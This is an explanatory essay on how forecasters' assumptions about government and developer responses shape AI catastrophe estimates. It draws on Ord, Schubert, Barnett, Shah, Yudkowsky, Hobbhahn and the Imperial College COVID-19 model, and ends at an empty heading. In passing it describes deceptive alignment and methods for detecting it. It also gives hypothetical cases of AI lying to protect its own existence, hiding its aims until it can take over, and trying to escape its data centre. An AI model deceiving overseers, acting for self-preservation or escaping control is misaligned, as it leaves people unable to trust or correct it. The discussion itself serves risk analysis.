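# How expectations about society's response shape views on AI risk

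## What a risk estimate assumes about society

People who study the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence often estimate the probability that AI will cause a catastrophe, usually within some stated period. Some count the deaths of a great many people as a catastrophe, while others count only existential catastrophe, which usually means human extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. Nothing of the kind has happened before, so there are no past cases from which to calculate the probability, and every published figure is a judgement. That judgement depends partly on what future AI systems will be able to do and how hard it will be to control them. It also depends on how people respond. Researchers may find ways to make the systems safer, companies may hold back a dangerous model, and governments may pass laws, sign treaties or stop development altogether. Anyone who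 estimates the risk has to assume something about these responses, whether or not they state the assumption.

Suppose two researchers, Anna and Ben, both think the chance of an AI catastrophe this century is 40% if nobody takes any steps beyond those already in place. This is their baseline estimate. Their all-things-considered estimates also account for how they expect governments and companies to respond. Anna expects them to do little, so her estimate is 35%. Ben expects a vigorous and competent response, so his is 5%.

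Suppose Anna and Ben hear only each other's final estimates. Anna may conclude from Ben's 5% that he does not understand how hard it is to control a system more capable than its makers, and Ben may conclude from her 35% that she expects AI to have abilities it will never have. They could then argue about the technology, on which they agree, without ever discussing what they disagree about, which is how people behave when they see a danger coming.

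Two researchers can also give the same estimate but disagree about how much it depends on society's response. A third researcher, Carla, has a baseline estimate of only 6% and expects almost no response, so she ends up at about 5%, as Ben does. If every AI law lapsed and funding for safety research ended, Ben's estimate would rise towards 40%, while Carla's would hardly change.

### Predictions and warnings

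These mix-ups are easy partly because the same sentence can be a prediction or a warning. In *Sleepwalk bias, self-defeating predictions and existential risk*, Schubert (2016) defines a prediction as what the speaker would bet on, and a warning as what the speaker thinks will happen unless people take appropriate action. "AI will probably end in disaster" could be either. A baseline estimate corresponds to a warning and an all-things-considered estimate to a prediction, but readers can't tell from a percentage alone which kind of estimate it is.

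Schubert thinks people switch between conditional and flat predictions without noticing. Extending a trend takes less thought than working out how people will interfere with it. Listeners also expect a serious alarm to prompt some action, so they don't expect a disaster that will happen only "if nobody does anything". A flat prediction of disaster is more frightening, which gives someone who wants action a reason to drop the "if". The resulting hybrids are too gloomy when a listener treats them as forecasts of what will actually happen, and Schubert counts them among the causes of what he calls sleepwalk bias, a tendency to underestimate how much people will do to avoid a foreseen disaster.

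A prediction that moves people to act can also make itself false. *Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating*, a later essay that builds on Schubert's, considers the case where announcing a high risk lowers the risk and announcing a low one raises it. For example, a forecast of 50% might frighten a government into measures that cut the risk to 10%, while a forecast of 10% might reassure it into leaving the risk at 50%. Either forecast would be wrong because the government believed it. A forecast somewhere in between might prompt just enough action to come true, but this isn't guaranteed. The essay recommends making more conditional predictions, which give one probability if the government acts and another if it does not. Publishing both may still change what the government does, but that by itself makes neither probability wrong.

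### Four meanings of "the probability of catastrophe"

The gap between warning and prediction is the widest one, but published estimates come in more than two kinds.

An estimate may assume that society takes no new steps to reduce the risk. Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who wrote *The Precipice* (2020), a book on existential risk, gave such an estimate in an interview about the book, *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020). He said that if humanity carries on mostly ignoring the dangers, the chance of an existential catastrophe this century from all causes together is about one in three. He was uneasy about the figure because "business as usual" is hard to define. The phrase means doing roughly what people do now, rather than nothing, but that could mean keeping efforts at their present level or letting them continue on their present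 path. If efforts have been growing, these are different futures with different risks.

Other estimates allow for ordinary responses and leave out only the extra effort of people who are already worried. In August 2019 the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah gave a very rough 90% chance that advanced AI would not cause human extinction by working against people, even "without any additional intervention from current longtermists" (AI Impacts, *Conversation with Rohin Shah*). Longtermists give great weight to humanity's long-run future, and many people who work on AI risk are longtermists. According to *Rohin Shah on reasons for AI optimism* (Bergal 2019), Shah's confidence rested largely on his belief that AI would develop gradually and that AI researchers would correct safety problems as they came up. The remaining 10% is therefore not a baseline estimate, because Shah had already counted a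 good deal of human effort. Bergal's summary shortens the condition to "without additional intervention", which a reader who saw only that version could easily take to mean that nobody did anything.

Ord's best-known number is an all-things-considered estimate, which allows for how society will respond. He puts the total risk of existential catastrophe over the next hundred years at one in six. "That's not a business as usual estimate," he told Wiblin and colleagues. He compared the situation to Russian roulette with two bullets in the gun, one of which humanity will probably take out before it pulls the trigger. He expects people to respond because the signs of danger will become impossible to ignore as the technologies mature, and because near misses will alert people to the risk. Ord also wrote in his book that figures based on business as usual would have been substantially higher, and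 that he thought them misleading as a guide to what will happen.

Ord's estimate of one in six already assumes that people will respond to the risk. Lowering the estimate because people will respond counts that response twice, and treating it as a reason to relax overlooks that Ord would have put the risk higher if he expected people to relax. Allowing for the response halves his estimate, but that adjustment is smaller than his margin of error. He wrote that each of his estimates could easily be three times higher or lower.

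Ord puts the risk from AI alone at one in ten. He estimates about a 50% chance that people build something more intelligent than humanity this century, and a 20% chance that humanity then loses control of its future. Without a response from society, his figure for AI would not necessarily be one in five, because the halving applies to the total of all risks, and he may expect the response to reduce some risks more than others.

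Shah's remaining 10% and Ord's one in ten are estimates of different risks under different assumptions. Shah left out extra work by longtermists, whereas Ord included every response he expects. Shah's estimate was for extinction, while Ord's was for the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, which also covers a permanent collapse or a permanent dystopia. Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that an AI that went badly wrong might not want to kill everyone. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates*, a review of the figures in Ord's book, finds it unclear whether his "unaligned artificial intelligence" includes systems that faithfully serve a malicious owner.

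An all-things-considered estimate can also change for reasons unrelated to society. In his February 2024 talk *The Precipice Revisited*, Ord separated two kinds of good news about the climate. Countries had emitted less than they would have under business as usual, so human action had lowered the risk. Scientists had also narrowed the range of warming to expect from a given amount of carbon, which showed that the worst cases had been less likely all along. A lower estimate alone does not show which of these happened. For AI, he saw many changes since the book but no clear direction for the overall risk.

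Finally, an estimate of the chance of catastrophe may assume a specific policy, such as an agreement among the major powers to pause the training of the largest models. This is a conditional forecast, meaning the probability of one event if another happens. It doesn't estimate how likely the pause is. Conditional forecasts are useful for comparing policies when the same forecaster gives figures for several policies and for no new policy.

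### The Imperial College report

Some well-known conditional figures come from the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. On 16 March 2020, a team at Imperial College London published *Impact of non-pharmaceutical interventions (NPIs) to reduce COVID-19 mortality and healthcare demand* (Ferguson, Laydon and colleagues, 2020). Their model simulated individuals in households, schools, workplaces and the wider community, and assumed that each infected person would infect 2.4 others if nobody took precautions. In that case, they projected that 81% of the population would catch the virus and about 510,000 people in Great Britain would die. The team then ran the model again with different measures in place.

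| What people do | Deaths in Great Britain |
|---|---|
| No controls, and nobody changes their behaviour | 510,000 |
| The sick isolate, their households quarantine, over-70s keep their distance | about 250,000 |
| The sick isolate, their households quarantine, everyone keeps their distance | 85,000 to 98,000 |
| The sick isolate, everyone keeps their distance, schools and universities close | 12,000 to 53,000 |
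| All of these: isolation, quarantine, distancing by everyone, closures | 8,700 to 39,000 |

The ranges in the last three rows depend on how many new intensive-care cases a week trigger the distancing and the closures, from 60 at the low end to 400 at the high end.

The figure of 510,000 deaths was a baseline for comparing the other rows. Ferguson and colleagues did not consider it a likely outcome, since they called the absence of any controls or changes in behaviour "unlikely" and thought it highly likely that people would change their habits even without orders. They based their main conclusion on the 250,000 figure instead. Even the best of the milder policies would overwhelm the hospitals, they argued, so suppressing the epidemic was the only viable strategy. BusinessLIVE's *Sobering study on Covid-19 has UK ramping up controls* (2020) said the government's previous plan could have led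 to 250,000 deaths, and reported that Prime Minister Boris Johnson had closed down social life on the same Monday.

Some readers mistook the no-response estimate for a forecast. Healthcare Purchasing News, an American trade publication, put the matching figures for the United States, 81% infected and 2.2 million dead, in its headline as a prediction and mentioned only in the body of the article that they assumed no response. Within days, Ferguson said that British deaths were unlikely to exceed 20,000 with restrictions in force and hospitals expanding. Critics said he had backtracked, but the number was lower because he now assumed that people would act. Truth or Fiction (2020), a fact-checking site, found that the estimate of how fast the virus spread had gone up, which on its own would have raised the no-response figure.

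Later events tested only one of his two numbers. Britain had recorded more than 235,000 deaths involving COVID-19 by the end of 2023, according to NDTV's *UK's Covid Lockdown Delay Led To 23,000 Excess Deaths* (2025). That is far above 20,000, though the count covers nearly four years and several waves, perhaps more than Ferguson had in mind. The count is very little help in judging the 510,000, because the scenario behind that figure never happened. One can only check it by examining what went into the model. Baseline estimates of AI risk have the same weakness. If governments and companies act and no catastrophe follows, we still won't know whether Anna and Ben's shared 40% was exactly right or far too high.

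### Three assumptions

To turn a baseline estimate into an all-things-considered one, a forecaster must judge whether society will act, whether its actions will work, and how fast AI capabilities will rise. Schubert lists similar factors in describing when people do sleepwalk into disaster. Some are reasons nobody acts, such as a danger that voters cannot see or rivals who each leave the work to the other. Others are a problem that proves technically harder than it first seemed and a catastrophe that arrives too fast for anyone to react.

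The expected reduction in risk is the chance that society acts multiplied by the effectiveness of the steps it takes. Effectiveness is the share of the baseline risk that the steps would remove if people took them. A useless law that is certain to pass leaves the risk unchanged, as does a perfect safeguard that no company installs. Effectiveness can vary widely between measures that all count as "doing something". In the Imperial simulations, the milder package prevented about half of the deaths, and the full one prevented more than nine tenths.

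The pace of capabilities, meaning how fast AI systems become able to do harder and longer tasks, matters mostly through its effect on the other two. When capabilities rise quickly, legislators have less time to notice a problem and agree on a remedy, and engineers have less time to find out whether the remedy works. The pandemic model shows how much timing can matter. With the full set of measures, it projected 8,700 deaths when the trigger was low and 39,000 when it was high. Heather Hallett, who chaired the official inquiry, later concluded that the response of the UK's four governments was often "too little, too late" (UK Covid-19 Inquiry, *Inquiry publishes second report and 19 recommendations*, 2025). But speed could also make people more likely to act. If Ord is right that unmistakable signs of power will stir people, a sudden leap in capability might produce a response that years of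 slow improvement would not.

Most published estimates combine all of this into a single figure. Shah's 90%, for example, depended on AI developing gradually, on researchers trying to fix what goes wrong, and on their fixes working. Someone who shared his trust in researchers but expected capabilities to jump suddenly would probably give a lower number, even if they thought an uncontrolled system was no more dangerous than Shah does.

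## The view that society will respond

Ben got from 40% to 5% by expecting a vigorous and competent response. Schubert offers a reason to lean towards Ben's view that isn't specific to AI. "Too often we postulate that people will sleepwalk into a disaster," he wrote in *Sleepwalk bias, self-defeating predictions and existential risk*. He had noticed how often people forecast disasters that others then worked to prevent. Marx thought the ruling classes would fail to avert a bloody revolution. Later forecasters predicted environmental collapse and exhausted resources, or feared that computers would fail at the start of 2000. Schubert thinks most or all of these cases could have ended in catastrophe if people had not worked to prevent it, and that the forecasters had left that effort out of their predictions.

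The two causes he gives, the habit of extending trends and the confusion of warnings with predictions, need different remedies. A forecaster who merely extended a trend should lower the estimate, while one who meant to give a warning should keep the estimate and state the assumptions behind it.

Readers of the essay responded with examples of disasters that people did sleepwalk into, including the First World War, the sinking of the Titanic and the financial crisis of 2008. Schubert replied that he had never denied such cases. He had claimed that people expect sleepwalking more often than it happens, so a disaster counts against this claim only if forecasters had wrongly expected somebody to prevent it. Another reader pointed out that testing the claim would require a representative sample of past warnings and their outcomes. Nobody in the discussion had one, so the size of the bias is unknown.

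Schubert asks for only a modest adjustment. When a reader cited the cartoonist Scott Adams's "law" that humanity always finds a way to avoid a slow-moving disaster it can see coming, Schubert said his own claim was weaker. He said sleepwalk bias is one consideration to weigh against others, which might leave forecasters too optimistic overall. People who study existential risk may have the bias, or they may have thought about it enough to overcome it or even overcorrect. He also suspects that forecasters fail to distinguish dangers that people are likely to sleepwalk into, such as those that arrive too fast for a reaction, from dangers they are likely to prevent. If so, the right discount would vary from risk to risk.

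He also wrote that "if pessimistic predictions may be self-defeating, so may optimistic predictions," and he thought that, given the stakes, it would be dangerous to cut back work on existential risk because of the argument.

### An inattentive humanity

Schubert later applied the same thinking to a story about the coming decades by Marius Hobbhahn, an AI safety researcher. In it, someone uses AI to make a virus that kills about a thousand people, one model tries to found a cult that will free it from its data centre, and a medical model breaks into a large cluster of processors. The public forgets each incident as quickly as it would an oil spill. Schubert found this implausible. People understand oil spills, and one spill doesn't make them expect a wave of others. He thought they would be much more alarmed by harm from a poorly understood technology that grows more powerful every year.

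Matthew Barnett, an AI forecaster, took up this exchange in *My thoughts on the social response to AI risk*, an essay published on 1 November 2023, a few days after President Biden signed an executive order on AI safety. Barnett (2023) wrote that many stories about AI risk rest on "the assumption of an inattentive humanity", which usually goes unstated. In these stories, society ignores the risk and passes no substantial safety rules unless a small circle of AI risk researchers intervenes dramatically.

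Barnett grants that the assumption makes sense in stories where a small group suddenly creates a very powerful AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI risk, said in a 2011 debate that he pictured "a brain in a box in a basement". In this scenario, a small team finds some deep insights and builds a program that can rewrite itself, and its intelligence explodes within weeks or hours. In 2017 Yudkowsky added that no event would work as a fire alarm that made it common knowledge that the time to act had come. If AI has no visible effects until the last moment, legislators have nothing to react to. Barnett thinks that picture, at least taken literally, is now very unlikely. He expects companies to release increasingly powerful systems on a large scale, and governments to regulate them as they have regulated many earlier technologies.

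JWS, a commenter on Barnett's essay, suggested a more political explanation for the oversight. In this account, much early thinking about AI risk came from a libertarian-leaning Californian circle that assumed governments don't know what they are doing and won't do anything. Barnett replied that he broadly shared those leanings but had still expected governments to regulate AI, though not thoughtfully, because they generally regulate frightening new technologies.

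His evidence came from 2023. Besides Biden's order, there was a British summit on AI safety, a congressional hearing on AI risk, talk of imminent legislation and heavy press coverage of language models. Leading AI scientists signed a statement that named extinction as a risk, and an open letter called for a pause in training larger models. Barnett inferred that more powerful systems should provoke a stronger reaction, since all this had happened while AI was still fairly harmless and had little effect on the economy. The timing also suggested to him that impressive language models had prompted the attention, more than any campaign by effective altruists, the movement to which many people worried about AI risk belong.

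The first inference is the better one. The second is weaker because the pause letter came from the Future of Life Institute and the extinction statement from the Center for AI Safety, both of which exist largely to reduce catastrophic risks. The language models may have made people ready to listen, but we can't tell from that year how governments would have behaved if nobody had been campaigning. Most items on the list are also signs of attention rather than steps to mitigate risk. The executive order did place duties on companies, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

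### Barnett's forecast

Barnett went beyond predicting some kind of regulation. He had asked Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, which policies he still expected governments not to adopt. Habryka named any system of tests that is robust to deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during testing as a strategy for pursuing hidden aims. Many people who worry about AI regard deceptive alignment as the core of the problem. Regulators who missed it could pass many rules without addressing the main danger.

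For that to happen, Barnett reasoned, either policymakers must not care much about deception or superficial tests must quickly reassure them. He doubted both, for the same reasons he expected regulation. People think ahead and often take the advice of well-informed experts. Capabilities will rise "continuously and noticeably over years", which gives researchers time to study and demonstrate how individual models fail. And people naturally want AI systems not to kill everyone. If deception turns out to be extremely hard to detect, he expected researchers to show this by building models that deceive on purpose, and regulators to tighten the rules as the evidence grows.

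He put a number on it. He gave a 60–90% probability that before 2035 the United States will adopt AI safety rules with sensible requirements for uncovering deception in the most powerful models. Among the methods he would count are:

- testing a model rigorously inside a simulation;
- altering its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that it becomes something like drunk, and then questioning it;
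- having a second model act as a lie detector;
- examining the model's internal workings for hidden motives;
- making many slightly different copies in the hope that one is honest and exposes the rest.

He also wrote a question for the prediction site Manifold that spells out the conditions, so other people can bet on whether he is right.

Barnett's forecast covers whether the rules will exist, not how well they will work, and he says he isn't claiming that any of the methods is foolproof. Their effectiveness makes a large difference to the risk estimate. Suppose a forecaster starts from Anna and Ben's baseline of 40%, gives the rules a 75% chance, the middle of Barnett's range, and thinks they would remove half the risk. The estimate falls to 25%. Even if the chance were 90%, the rules would have to remove about 97% of the risk to bring the estimate down to Ben's 5%. This doesn't refute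 Ben, since society might do more than make rules on deception, but he needs a good deal more than Barnett's forecast to support his estimate.

### Would developers ignore a lethal system?

Shah's case depends more on the people who build AI than on the governments that regulate it. He was a doctoral student at Berkeley when he gave his 90% estimate in 2019, and he now leads Google DeepMind's team working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people.

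Bergal called the figure unusually large, and it is easy to overstate if its limits are ignored. Shah told AI Impacts that he was imagining a world where the field of AI safety disappeared but its existing work remained and conscientious AI researchers carried on. The figure covers only AI systems that pursue goals other than people's own, so it excludes the case of a dictator with a perfectly obedient AI. It was also his view before adjusting for other researchers' opinions. He said afterwards that on another day he might have answered 80% or 95%.

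Some of his reasons are technical. He expected AI systems to become easier to interpret as they improved, because they would come to use concepts that people also use. He also doubted that they would pursue a single goal as relentlessly as the classic arguments assume. If he was right on either point, the risk is lower even if nobody responds to it. His 90% therefore reflects less worry about the technology as well as trust in people, and someone who shared only the trust should give a lower figure.

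The social part of the argument is that if AI improves gradually, systems will fail in smaller ways before any can fail in a way that kills everyone. Shah found it hard to imagine an AI causing extinction without deceiving people, and he would be very surprised if nobody had caught an earlier, less competent system trying to deceive people. Developers would then investigate and fix the cause, because extinction would be as bad for them as for everyone else. For the same reason, he worried less than most about a reckless race. Threatening to destroy a rival is useful in a nuclear standoff, but an AI catastrophe would also destroy whoever caused it, and a slight lead isn't worth that risk.

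Others doubted that developers would fix the underlying causes of problems. In an online discussion of the interview, a critic argued that machine learning researchers habitually try one change after another until something seems to work. He gave the example of a popular kind of image generator that failed to learn whole categories of its training pictures. He said researchers took a while to notice the flaw and then patched it without removing it. Shah thought this example showed little, because little depended on those pictures.

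Shah replied by asking whether developers would ignore extremely compelling evidence that any AI system run with more than a certain amount of computing power "would definitely kill us all". If they wouldn't, then whether they ignore a problem depends on how bad it would be and how strong the evidence is. Biased AI systems are a real problem, but he thinks people keep using them because the benefits outweigh the harm. The long-term dangers would be far worse but are not obviously real. If they are real, he expects better evidence to appear, and people will then face a problem that is both terrible and clear.

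The critic agreed that nobody sane would run the lethal system. The thought experiment therefore counts against the view that developers would be reckless whatever they knew. It is less relevant to the more likely case, where the evidence is suggestive and experts disagree about it. The critic expected developers in that position to look for a workaround instead of stopping. His example was Uber's self-driving unit, which had programmed its test cars to wait one second before braking after detecting an emergency, because it feared that false alarms would cause needless violent manoeuvres. Shah accepted this as evidence against his position.

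They also disagreed about how bad an accident would have to be to change the field's habits. The critic thought it would have to be on the scale of Chernobyl, and that an AI able to cause such an accident would already be close to causing a global catastrophe, so an accident that changed the field without being a global catastrophe might never happen. Shah thought a much smaller accident would be enough if the AI seemed to cause harm knowingly. He imagined a care robot that reports that all its patients are well, in order to protect its own existence, until one of them dies and people find out why.

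### How much depends on gradual progress

Shah told AI Impacts that gradual progress was the most important of his reasons. If AI went from below human level to far above it within a week, he would put the chance of doom at about 70%, perhaps more. He trusted this figure less than his others because he could hardly picture such a world.

Shah's optimism depends heavily on his belief that progress will be gradual. He puts the risk at 10% overall and 70% after a sudden jump, so he can't think a jump is more than about 14% likely, because a 14% chance of a 70% risk already accounts for the full 10%. Someone who agreed with him about everything else but gave a jump a 50% chance would put the risk at 35% or more. Barnett's argument also depends on gradual progress. It is the second of his three reasons, and the first depends on it because experts have little to show legislators until the systems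 start to misbehave.

Shah used "gradual" to mean without leaps, and noted that gradual progress could still be fast in calendar time. The distinction matters more in his interview with Wiblin, recorded in December 2025 and published in June 2026. He still thinks AI development proceeds smoothly, and that a huge unexpected jump from one model to the next is unlikely. But he also thinks an intelligence explosion will probably happen eventually, with AI systems doing the research that produces better AI systems. Progress would remain smooth relative to the computing power and labour put into it, but the amount of both would increase each month. He expects this to take years, rather than months, from the first automated researchers.

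He thinks safety research could largely keep up. It resembles the research that makes AI more capable, so the same systems could speed up both if companies devote the computing power to it. He told Wiblin he was less hopeful about governance, which takes different skills and where people may not want AI to do their work. Speeding up governance is one of two things he would work on if he had to change careers. So in an intelligence explosion, Shah's argument about researchers might hold while Barnett's argument about governments fails.

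Even if progress is smooth, an AI that knew roughly when it would become powerful enough to take over could behave well until then, as Shah said in the transcript published by 80,000 Hours, the careers organisation behind Wiblin's podcast. He still expects to see many of the underlying problems in advance, such as the difficulty of supervising a system whose reasoning people can't follow. But safeguards developed on weaker systems would have to keep working once an AI was powerful enough to take over, and he takes little reassurance from the good behaviour of today's models that they will.

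Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher who gave an optimistic interview in 2019, estimated then that AI reduced the expected value of the future by about 10%. According to 80,000 Hours, he argued in his 2026 Hinton Lectures that capabilities will probably rise much faster in 2027 and 2028 as AI automates AI research. 80,000 Hours presented the lectures as a careful thinker finally sounding the alarm. Someone can worry more about the pace of AI progress and still expect people to respond well once they see the danger. If the pace changed Christiano's mind, the optimism of 2019 was weaker in its assumptions about pace than in its assumptions about human nature.

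### Acting and acting well

Barnett thinks society's response could fall short. He expects governments to adopt "reasonable-looking regulations" against the most obvious risks, but says these may sometimes miss their aims. He admits that the world could act aggressively and barely change the probability of extinction, either because the rules are poorly designed or because making AI safe is so difficult that no normal amount of regulation would be enough. In the second case, the right policy might be an indefinite worldwide pause, but he sees no strong evidence that the problem is that hard.

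Barnett's example of a law that went wrong is the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which the US Congress passed in 1998 with strong support from both parties. Congress wanted to stop people copying films and music illegally over the internet, which was still new. One provision made it an offence to get around the digital locks that publishers put on their products, even when the copying infringed no copyright. Some critics say the provision has discouraged research on cryptography around the world, leaving computer systems less secure while doing little to reduce illegal copying. Barnett is unsure exactly what to learn from the episode, except that legislators easily get things wrong when they don't fully understand a technology.

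In 1998, Congress saw a problem coming, acted early and agreed on a remedy, but the remedy still did harm. This is in some tension with another of Barnett's predictions, that AI rules will turn out roughly as they would if mainstream safety researchers from LessWrong were in charge of them. The prediction could still hold if legislators handle the most frightening risks carefully and the details badly. With deception, though, the details may be decisive, because a test that a deceptive model can pass is worse than no test if it persuades a regulator to approve the model.

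Barnett worries most that governments might hastily adopt rules based on mistaken ideas of the risk, which would reduce it slightly and do a great deal of harm in other ways. How much that should bother someone depends on how high they think the risk would be without the rules, and Barnett evidently does not think it would be high. In April 2024, in *Matthew_Barnett's Quick takes*, a thread he opened in 2020, he said his views made him more optimistic about AI and less likely to support heavy regulation. Part of his optimism comes from a technical argument he made in *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*. He argued that judging an action is usually easier than producing it, so people should be able to supervise a system slightly smarter than they are, train it to behave, and use it to help align the next one. Anyone who rejects that argument has more risk left to reduce and should be more willing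 to accept clumsy rules.

Shah's recent account of the companies is more guarded than his hypothetical about lethal evidence. In his 80,000 Hours interview with Wiblin, he said that a model has to meet about a hundred requirements, and that a change that makes it safer can unexpectedly upset several others. Companies therefore manage only a few safety improvements at a time, and he thinks outsiders should treat them as apathetic, even though in his experience they do care. He also expects that a company would find a way out of a published commitment if it wanted one, so he would rather have outside experts with enough access to check what companies do.

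### What would stay neglected

None of these writers concludes that people should stop working on AI risk. Shah, who works on it for a living, said in the 80,000 Hours transcript that a danger only has to be plausible to justify a good deal of effort, and he thinks this one is. Christiano guessed in 2019 that a concerted effort could halve the risk, which he put at 10%. The view matters more for deciding which problems deserve the effort.

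Barnett wants the AI risk community to consider what others will do anyway and to set a higher bar for treating a problem as neglected. Companies and regulators may tackle deceptive alignment, long one of the community's central concerns, without its help. AI may also get regulated without the community pushing for it. He would put less effort into public campaigns and more into cautious expert advice to make the rules thoughtful and well targeted.

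Barnett suggests value drift as a problem that might stay neglected. This is the possibility that the values of AI systems will shift over the long run until they no longer resemble anything people wanted. He also has some sympathy for an argument by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, that AI systems may come under evolutionary pressures. If such problems turn out to be easy or hopeless, Barnett would turn to improving institutions or preventing futures with suffering on an enormous scale.

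Shah's reasoning supports a similar conclusion. Developers' self-interest protects people best against disasters that would kill the developers, and much less against a future that kills nobody but is far worse than it could have been. When a commenter raised this, Shah agreed that, other things being equal, such outcomes were more likely than extinction. He also agreed that if people can be expected to heed strong warnings, researchers have more reason to work on problems beyond stopping AI from deceiving or opposing its users.

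The advice to campaign less is riskier, because it relies on attention that campaigners may have helped to create. If legislators took up AI in 2023 purely because language models startled them, campaigners can turn to other work with little loss. But if the open letters and years of earlier argument also helped, the forecast would become less likely to come true if campaigners relied on it and campaigned less, which is the danger Schubert saw in optimistic predictions like Barnett's.

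## The view that society will respond too little or too late

Anna expects governments and companies to do so little that she lowers her estimate only from 40% to 35%. Most of the case for her view concerns people who want to be safe but wait for others to show alarm first, or who fear that a rival will go ahead if they stop. One can agree with her without thinking that people are stupid or don't mind dying.

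### No fire alarm

Yudkowsky (2017), in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, argued that the real function of a fire alarm is to make it socially acceptable to leave the building, rather than to tell people about a fire, as most would say. He began with a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Latané and Darley had students fill in a questionnaire while the room filled with smoke. In five of eight groups of three, nobody reacted or reported the smoke, even when it made them cough. In later versions, students who were alone responded 75% of the time, while students sitting with two actors who pretended not to care responded 10% of the time. Nobody wants to look panicky, so each student tries to seem calm while checking on the others, and sees only other people who seem calm.

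When a fire alarm sounds, people can walk out without looking foolish, because everyone hears it and knows that everyone else has heard it. The alarm has this effect even though it is weaker evidence of a fire than smoke coming from under a door. Yudkowsky couldn't remember ever leaving a building because of an alarm and finding that there was a fire.

Yudkowsky expected AI to produce many warning signs, but none that would convince everyone it was time to act, because experts would dispute what each one meant. An impressive result can mean that AI has advanced or that the task was easier than it looked. When the computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, researchers mostly learned that a machine could play chess using methods that were little use for anything else. Yudkowsky thought AlphaGo, the program that mastered the board game Go, was better evidence of general progress,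 but anyone could still reply that Go had turned out to be easy too.

Yudkowsky also didn't expect experts to raise the alarm. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, and three years later he oversaw the first one. At a conference where a panel of well-known AI researchers had agreed that AGI was far off, Yudkowsky asked them to name the least impressive thing they were very confident nobody could do within two years. After a silence, two of them offered tentative answers. He concluded that the panelists' confidence about the distant future didn't come from any model of how the field would progress.

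Some leading researchers had said they would believe AGI was close only if they could see how to build it with their present tools, stopped finding their own work difficult, or were struck by how clever an AI seemed in conversation. Yudkowsky replied that work at the frontier always feels difficult to the people doing it, and that AGI would be more or less finished by the time the other signs appeared.

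Yudkowsky also doubted that people who had ignored the problem for years would handle it well after a shock, which he called the law of continued failure. In his example, a country that protects its bank accounts with nine-digit passwords won't become competent when thieves reveal a hundred million of them, because a country that could respond well would never have chosen such passwords. This seems too strong as a general law. The British government changed course on COVID-19 on the day the Imperial College team published its figures. The inquiry later judged the response "too little, too late", which suggests that Yudkowsky was partly right, but a late correction still saves lives if the disaster unfolds over months.

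Part of Yudkowsky's forecast now looks wrong. He expected the heads of major AI research groups to go on mocking fears of extinction until the end, but the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed the 2023 statement that named it as a risk. The worry became respectable even though people still disagreed about when AGI would arrive. In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* (2023), Yudkowsky wrote that friends had told him how people outside the industry react when they first hear of the risk: "maybe we should not build AGI, then." This gave him "a tiny flash of hope". The reaction also fits the smoke experiment, since someone with no colleagues in AI is more like the student alone in the room. But people can say this to a friend without giving anything up, while a company that acted on it might have to give up a profitable product.

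A larger weakness is that the argument is mainly about when AGI will arrive. It gives good reasons to think people won't agree that AGI is five years away, but they may not need to agree on that before they act. A legislator can demand safety tests because a model has helped someone make a weapon, whatever they think about AGI. Yudkowsky makes a similar point with an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which astronomers know that aliens will land in thirty years and people should start preparing today. The lack of an alarm therefore matters most if legislators insist on certainty before they act.

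One reader of the essay pointed out that people obey fire alarms partly because schools have drilled them since childhood. Governments could likewise agree in advance which test result would trigger which measure, so that nobody would have to be the first to look frightened. Yudkowsky had seen no convincing proposal for an alarm and expected any two people who wrote one to choose completely different signs.

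### Incidents that people forget

Schubert and Barnett both expect society to act in response to warning shots, which are harmful or alarming incidents that fall short of a catastrophe. Hobbhahn's story of the coming decades, which Schubert found implausible, includes many such incidents but very little useful action.

*The next decades might be wild* (Hobbhahn, 2022) describes a scenario in which hackers steal a drug company's AI model and publish it in the name of democracy. Someone then uses the model to design a virus and releases it at the airport in Dubai. The virus kills about a thousand people and dies out only because it kills its victims faster than it spreads. A slightly different virus could have killed up to two billion. Legislators pass no major law because "only" a thousand people died, and the public forgets within a week. Other accidents cause billions of dollars of damage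 but stay in the news for only a few days.

Barnett used this story as an example of "an inattentive humanity". The people in it do forget, but they also demand regulation of AI companies, much as people demanded regulation of banks after 2008. Legislators struggle to define AI, have close ties to the companies and fear losing the tax revenue, so they pass laws that improve their ratings but achieve almost nothing. Companies quickly find ways around the rules on human oversight. By the 2040s, each powerful system is like a coin toss between an enormous profit and a small disaster. The companies continue to take the risk because they keep the profits while others bear most of the damage.

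Schubert replies that harm from a new and growing technology alarms people more than an oil spill does. This is a convincing answer to the claim that people would soon forget an AI disaster. It is hard to believe that a thousand deaths from an AI-designed virus would be out of the news in a week. But his reply is less convincing about whether society would respond effectively, because frightened voters can still get a useless law. Novelty also wears off, so the tenth incident may frighten people less than the first.

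Hobbhahn had low confidence in the details and wrote the story partly as an exercise in thinking through AI progress step by step. The story shows how a response could fail, but not how likely that is. In April 2023 he added that his dates were too late and that he expected many of the events he had placed in the 2030s to happen before 2030. That would leave legislators less time, though incidents that come close together may be harder to forget.

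People can also get used to AI even if no accident happens. *People will try to make ASI* is a dialogue about artificial superintelligence, AI that far surpasses people. One character, Alice, says that machines now hold fluent conversations and beat people in programming contests, and that many people already find this normal. She expects people to keep finding reasons why each new ability was to be expected.

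A newer argument, from 2026, is that frequent and scattered incidents dull attention instead of building it. AlphaGo's success and the release of ChatGPT were distinct events that newspapers could explain. Companies now release improved models so often that a casual reader notices only steady progress. People also worry about different harms, such as chatbots that encourage suicide, lost jobs or new weapons, so they may be waiting for different warning shots. And because they get their news from separate feeds, an incident that one group takes as proof of danger may look like hype to another.

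Nobody has measured this effect, and it could work the other way. If AI harms many kinds of people, they could form a broad alliance, provided they blame a common cause, such as companies releasing systems they don't understand. If they blame different causes, their separate demands may weaken a law. In Hobbhahn's story, a bill that would have made companies check their models for basic failures picks up so many clauses on inequality, cybersecurity and autonomous weapons that safety becomes a small part of it.

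### Racing towards a shared disaster

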